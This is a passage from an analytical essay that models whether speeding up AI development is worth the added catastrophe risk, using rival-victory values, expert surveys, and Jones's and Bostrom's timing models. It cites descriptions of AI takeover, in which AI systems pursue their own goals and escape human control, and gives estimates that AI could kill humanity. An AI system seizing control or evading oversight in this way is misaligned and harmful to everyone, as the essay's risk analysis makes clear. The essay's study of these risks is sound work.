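| 0 | 18 points |
| −50 | 32 points |

Someone who thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as a catastrophe should therefore accept about six times as much added risk as someone who thinks it would be somewhat disappointing. Two people who agree about the dangers of AI can still disagree about racing because they view the rival differently.

A negative B means that the rival's victory would be worse than the catastrophe. If B is −150, a 60% chance of 100 and a 40% chance of −150 average out to zero, so speeding up would be worthwhile at any added risk short of certain catastrophe. Below −300, even the future after speeding up has a negative average value, so the catastrophe scores higher than either option. Anyone who reaches that conclusion should first doubt their estimate of B. Most people would presumably rather live under a harsh dictatorship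 than have everyone die, so ordinary repression is not enough to make B negative, though a regime that deliberately inflicted suffering on a vast scale might be.

The level of r matters less than how much danger the extra speed adds. With B at 40, the largest acceptable added risk is 10.4 points if r is 2% and 5.3 points if r is 50%. But people who think AI is very dangerous usually think haste is dangerous too. If haste raised r by a fifth, it would add 0.4 points to a 2% risk and 10 points to a 50% risk, so speeding up would make sense only in the first case.

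If the rival responds by speeding up just as much, q returns to 60% and both countries have added risk without improving their chances of leading. Suppose each country considers the other's victory as bad as a catastrophe. The leader would accept up to 18 points of added risk, and the rival, which has less to lose because it is behind, would accept about 25. If both went to their limits, the chance of catastrophe would rise from 10% to more than 50%, and neither would be more likely to lead.

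### What if the risk depends on who leads?

The calculation has so far treated the two frames separately by assuming that a catastrophe is equally likely whoever leads, but a careful leader may make one less likely.

Suppose the risk is 5% if the preferred actor leads and 17.5% if the rival does. The overall risk is still 10%, but with B at 80, the largest added risk worth accepting rises from 2.8 to 4.6 percentage points. Even if both actors would use their victory equally well (B and G both at 100), it would be worth accepting up to 1.9 points to put the safer one in the lead.

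However, the preferred actor may be safer only because it takes its time. Suppose hurrying makes its own AI more dangerous and does not affect the rival's. With B at 80, hurrying stops being worthwhile once the preferred actor's own risk rises from 5% to about 10.8%. The actor would still be much safer than its rival, but the world would be better off if it had not hurried. A company that defends racing because it is more careful than its competitors therefore has to show that it can stay nearly as careful while racing.

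### Which terms do Karnofsky's open questions change?

In his Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky wished he could say how much weight each frame deserves, and listed questions whose answers would help.

The difficulty of alignment mainly affects r and Δr. Some people think alignment is so hard that the only hope of solving it is to have a great deal of time and no race. Others think it will be easy, or that the worry is confused. If it is easy, Δr is close to zero and almost any improvement in q is worth having, as long as G is greater than B.

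But harder alignment does not always mean a larger Δr. If the problem would take a century to solve, reaching advanced AI two years sooner would hardly change the risk. The risk r would be very high and Δr very small, so the calculation would favor speeding up toward a probable catastrophe. The sensible response would be not to build the AI at all, but the calculation does not include that option.

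**How soon will transformative AI arrive?** If it arrives soon, safety researchers have less time, so r is higher. Each lost month is also a larger share of that time, so Δr is probably higher too. But today's governments and companies are more likely to be the ones that matter, so G and B are easier to judge. If transformative AI is decades away, the country that looks better today may not be better by then.

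Fast progress might also change governments, so a country could win the race after losing the democratic government its supporters wanted to win. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes a survey that asked experts about the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies. The median expert saw a roughly 25% chance that at least two of them will have become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progresses rapidly.

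**How suddenly will it arrive?** *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* explains that a sudden acceleration could effectively turn a short lead into one of many years. That would increase G − B, because the winner would have more power to impose its choices. It would also increase r, because people would have less time to notice problems and respond. A sudden arrival therefore strengthens the case for both frames.

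If transformative AI arrives gradually, it might be easier to avoid choosing between the two frames. Ord thinks the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence, because people could see the danger in existing systems instead of having to imagine it. Such an agreement could lower r without requiring either country to win.

**Should states or companies lead?** The answer affects q, G and B, because it changes who could lead. Someone might greatly prefer the United States to China but find that G depends on whether a president, a company's board or a court controls the American AI. Karnofsky also asks what we should hope a government or company would do with the power to speed up science enormously. Until someone answers that, G is largely a guess about what a winner without a plan would do.

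### How likely is a catastrophe?

The informal survey that Karnofsky cites, in which answers ranged from under 5% to over 95%, dates from 2021. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* reports that only 44 people replied, about 38% of those who received it. The median answer was 20% for harm caused by too little technical safety research and 30% for harm caused by AI that did not do what the people deploying it wanted.

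The questions, which *Predict responses to the “existential risk from AI” survey* reproduces, were about a "drastically less" valuable future. People could survive and even be fairly happy in such a future, so the answers are not estimates of the chance of extinction. The low response rate is another reason for caution, since people with strong views may have been more likely to reply.

Experts still disagree widely about how likely AI is to lead to doom. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. The article also notes that "doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control.

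The most prominent warnings of 2026 also differ in what they measure. Paul Christiano, a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board, helped invent the method of training AI from human feedback. In September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). In November, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026) described the risk of an AI takeover within three years as high. He defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and deciding what happens on Earth, with nobody able to stop them. He thinks many people would probably die, but the definition does not require it.

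Christiano also said that the chance of a takeover would be about 50% if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hopes the real chance is much lower because they won't go that fast, though he thinks it would remain exceptionally high even with realistic government responses. He has no quantitative model behind these estimates and regards all such numbers as subjective opinions.

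Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*. He said the danger did not come from present models. His claim is narrower than Christiano's and covers a longer period, but the two estimates are compatible. If two thirds of takeovers killed everyone, for example, a 15% chance of a takeover within three years would mean a 10% chance of extinction from such a takeover.

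Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that inside a laboratory, a 10% estimate can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Most people hear it like a 10% chance that their plane will crash. That interpretation assumes more knowledge than anyone has, but the uncertainty isn't reassuring, because few people would board a plane whose safety was that uncertain.

In the AI Futures Project's latest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that, without a substantial deliberate slowdown, AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. These forecasts mainly help to answer Karnofsky's question about how soon transformative AI will arrive. They are not estimates of r, because both could come true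 without a catastrophe.

The two kinds of forecast are easy to confuse. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi quotes Lifland as very worried that humanity might lose control of its future within 3–12 months, but the quote doesn't give a probability. Zvi distinguishes the time until AI has some ability, the time until humans can no longer change course, and the time until everyone is dead. He thinks there is a somewhat less than even chance that AI able to take over AI research will arrive in 2027.

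The most useful estimates for weighing the frames compare a fast path with a slow one, because they give some information about Δr. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly.

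Suppose a country could cause this whole 8-point increase by speeding up, and that doing so raised its chance of leading from 60% to 75%. Speeding up would then be worthwhile only if B were below about 52. But no single country can move the whole world from slow to rapid progress, so its own Δr should be smaller. The forecasts also cover disasters that most people would survive, and the slow and rapid worlds may differ in more than speed.

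### What does delay cost?

The calculation treats a good future as equally valuable whenever it arrives. But people lose something while they wait, so an action that speeds up AI might be worth more added risk.

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones uses a simple model to study how much extinction risk faster economic growth could justify. In the model, AI raises growth to 10% a year but brings a constant yearly risk of extinction. Americans value a year of life at about six times their annual consumption, so using the AI is worthwhile only while the growth rate is more than about six times the risk. The required ratio rises as people get richer and have more to lose.

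At a 2% yearly risk of extinction, the ratio of yearly growth to risk is only five, so people should stop using the AI at once. At 1%, the ratio is ten, and the answer depends on how much extra wealth improves well-being. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, people should use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the benefits of wealth fade faster, as economists often assume, they should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%.

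Jones also considers a single gamble at the moment people adopt the AI. The number γ measures how quickly the benefits of extra consumption fade, and the table gives the largest chance of extinction worth accepting:

| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

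When γ is 2 or 3, wealth cannot raise well-being above a certain ceiling, so even infinite wealth justifies little risk. Longer lives justify much more risk, because a longer life is the same kind of benefit as avoiding an early death. In the model, halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

Bostrom (2026) bases his argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* mainly on longer lives. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence might cure disease and ageing. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that they would have about 1,400 if everyone's risk of dying stayed as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. Launching superintelligence immediately, with a chance x of killing everyone, would then increase life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x must be below 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, x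 must be below 33%.

The 97% compares launching now with never launching. When people can wait for AI to become safer, Bostrom's best waiting time is

t = (1/s) · ln[p(m₀ + s)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if this is negative. Here p is the present risk, s is the rate at which safety work reduces it, m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), and m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400). If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% of its current level each year, people should wait 9.4 years. If it falls by half each year, they should wait 3.9 years, because the work is soon done. If it falls by only 1% a year, they should launch immediately, because waiting achieves too little.

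Bostrom's formula probably overstates the harm of a short delay. His 170,000 deaths a day amount to about 0.75% of humanity a year, but the formula's annual death rate, m₀, is 2.5%, because it assumes everyone has the same chance of dying each year whatever their age. If the starting risk is 10% and falls by a tenth each year, the best choice under the formula is to launch at once with a death rate of 2.5%, but to wait nearly five years with a rate of 0.75%. The wait is somewhat shorter if we allow for people getting older in the meantime.

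The lower rate also allows a rough estimate of how delay affects the comparison. If speeding up brings transformative AI two years sooner, about an additional 1.5% of people would live to benefit. If this makes the future 1.5% more valuable, then with B at 80, the largest added risk worth accepting rises from 2.8 points to about 4.1. That is a sizable change, but much smaller than the difference between a B of 80 and a B of 40.

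Bostrom thinks the best time for a pause is after developers have AI that is ready to become superintelligence but before they fully deploy it. Researchers could then study the real system and make rapid progress at first. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This conflicts with Gan's finding that waiting is safest while models are weak. Bostrom's main models include no danger from an AI that has been built but not deployed, whereas in Gan's model a more capable AI adds more danger each month. The Hugging Face attack suggests that a developer cannot simply hold a dangerous model back from deployment and study it.

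In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom objects to Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances. The criticism fits Bostrom's advice about the early stages better than his advice about the final stage. Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

### Which options are missing?

A choice between speeding up and holding back leaves out actions that change the other terms. With B at 80, a safety measure that lowered r by three points without affecting q would be worth about as much as raising the chance of leading by 15 points at no added risk. A government that found the two equally difficult would have no reason to prefer racing.

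Making defeat less terrible could also be valuable. With B at 40, a 15-point better chance of leading is worth 8.1 units of expected value before counting any added risk. An agreement that protected the loser's independence and gave it a share of the benefits might raise B from 40 to 60, which would be worth 7.2 units. If the agreement protected both countries, each would also have less reason to race. But a winner might be powerful enough to break the agreement.

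Waiting for more information is another missing option. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay AI until people can make it safer. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* by adding safety progress to the model and, after correcting an error in the code, found some cases in which a pause is best. In one of Bostrom's models, developers test an AI repeatedly, launch it soon if it keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. This does better than any launch date fixed in advance, provided the developers are willing to act on the results.

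Slowing down can also have side effects that Δr alone does not capture. Bostrom warns that a pause with an exemption for national security could push AI work into the military, and that the authority needed to enforce a pause could make the world more totalitarian. Either would lower G even if the pause reduced r.

### What if people disagree about what matters?

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only people already alive. He says in an online introduction to the paper that he had also planned to analyze the goal of minimizing existential risk, but left it out because the paper was already long.

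Including future generations could reverse the result. If humanity would otherwise flourish for a million years, a year's delay would remove about a millionth of that future, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than one in a million. In Bostrom's formula, waiting another year is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by about two percentage points. These thresholds differ by a factor of about 20,000, far more than experts' median estimates of the danger do.

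Caring about the future does not always favor caution, however. When Jones gives future people more weight and assumes that AI halves the death rate, the largest acceptable risk rises above 90%, because every later generation would live longer. But he compares AI now with no AI ever. If people could build the same AI safely a few years later, nearly all of those generations would still live longer.

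People alive today would also gain and lose unequally. Bostrom points out that someone who is old, sick or poor has more to gain from an early launch, and less to lose, than someone who is young and comfortable. An average doesn't show this conflict or who makes the decision. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that risks of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, but that selfish people who want to survive should accept even greater risks. The leaders of an AI company might therefore accept a risk that would be too great if they gave proper weight to future generations.

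Some people would object to any such gamble, however good the odds, unless those it might kill had agreed to it. Only giving those people a real say in the decision could answer this objection, so raising G or lowering r would not help.
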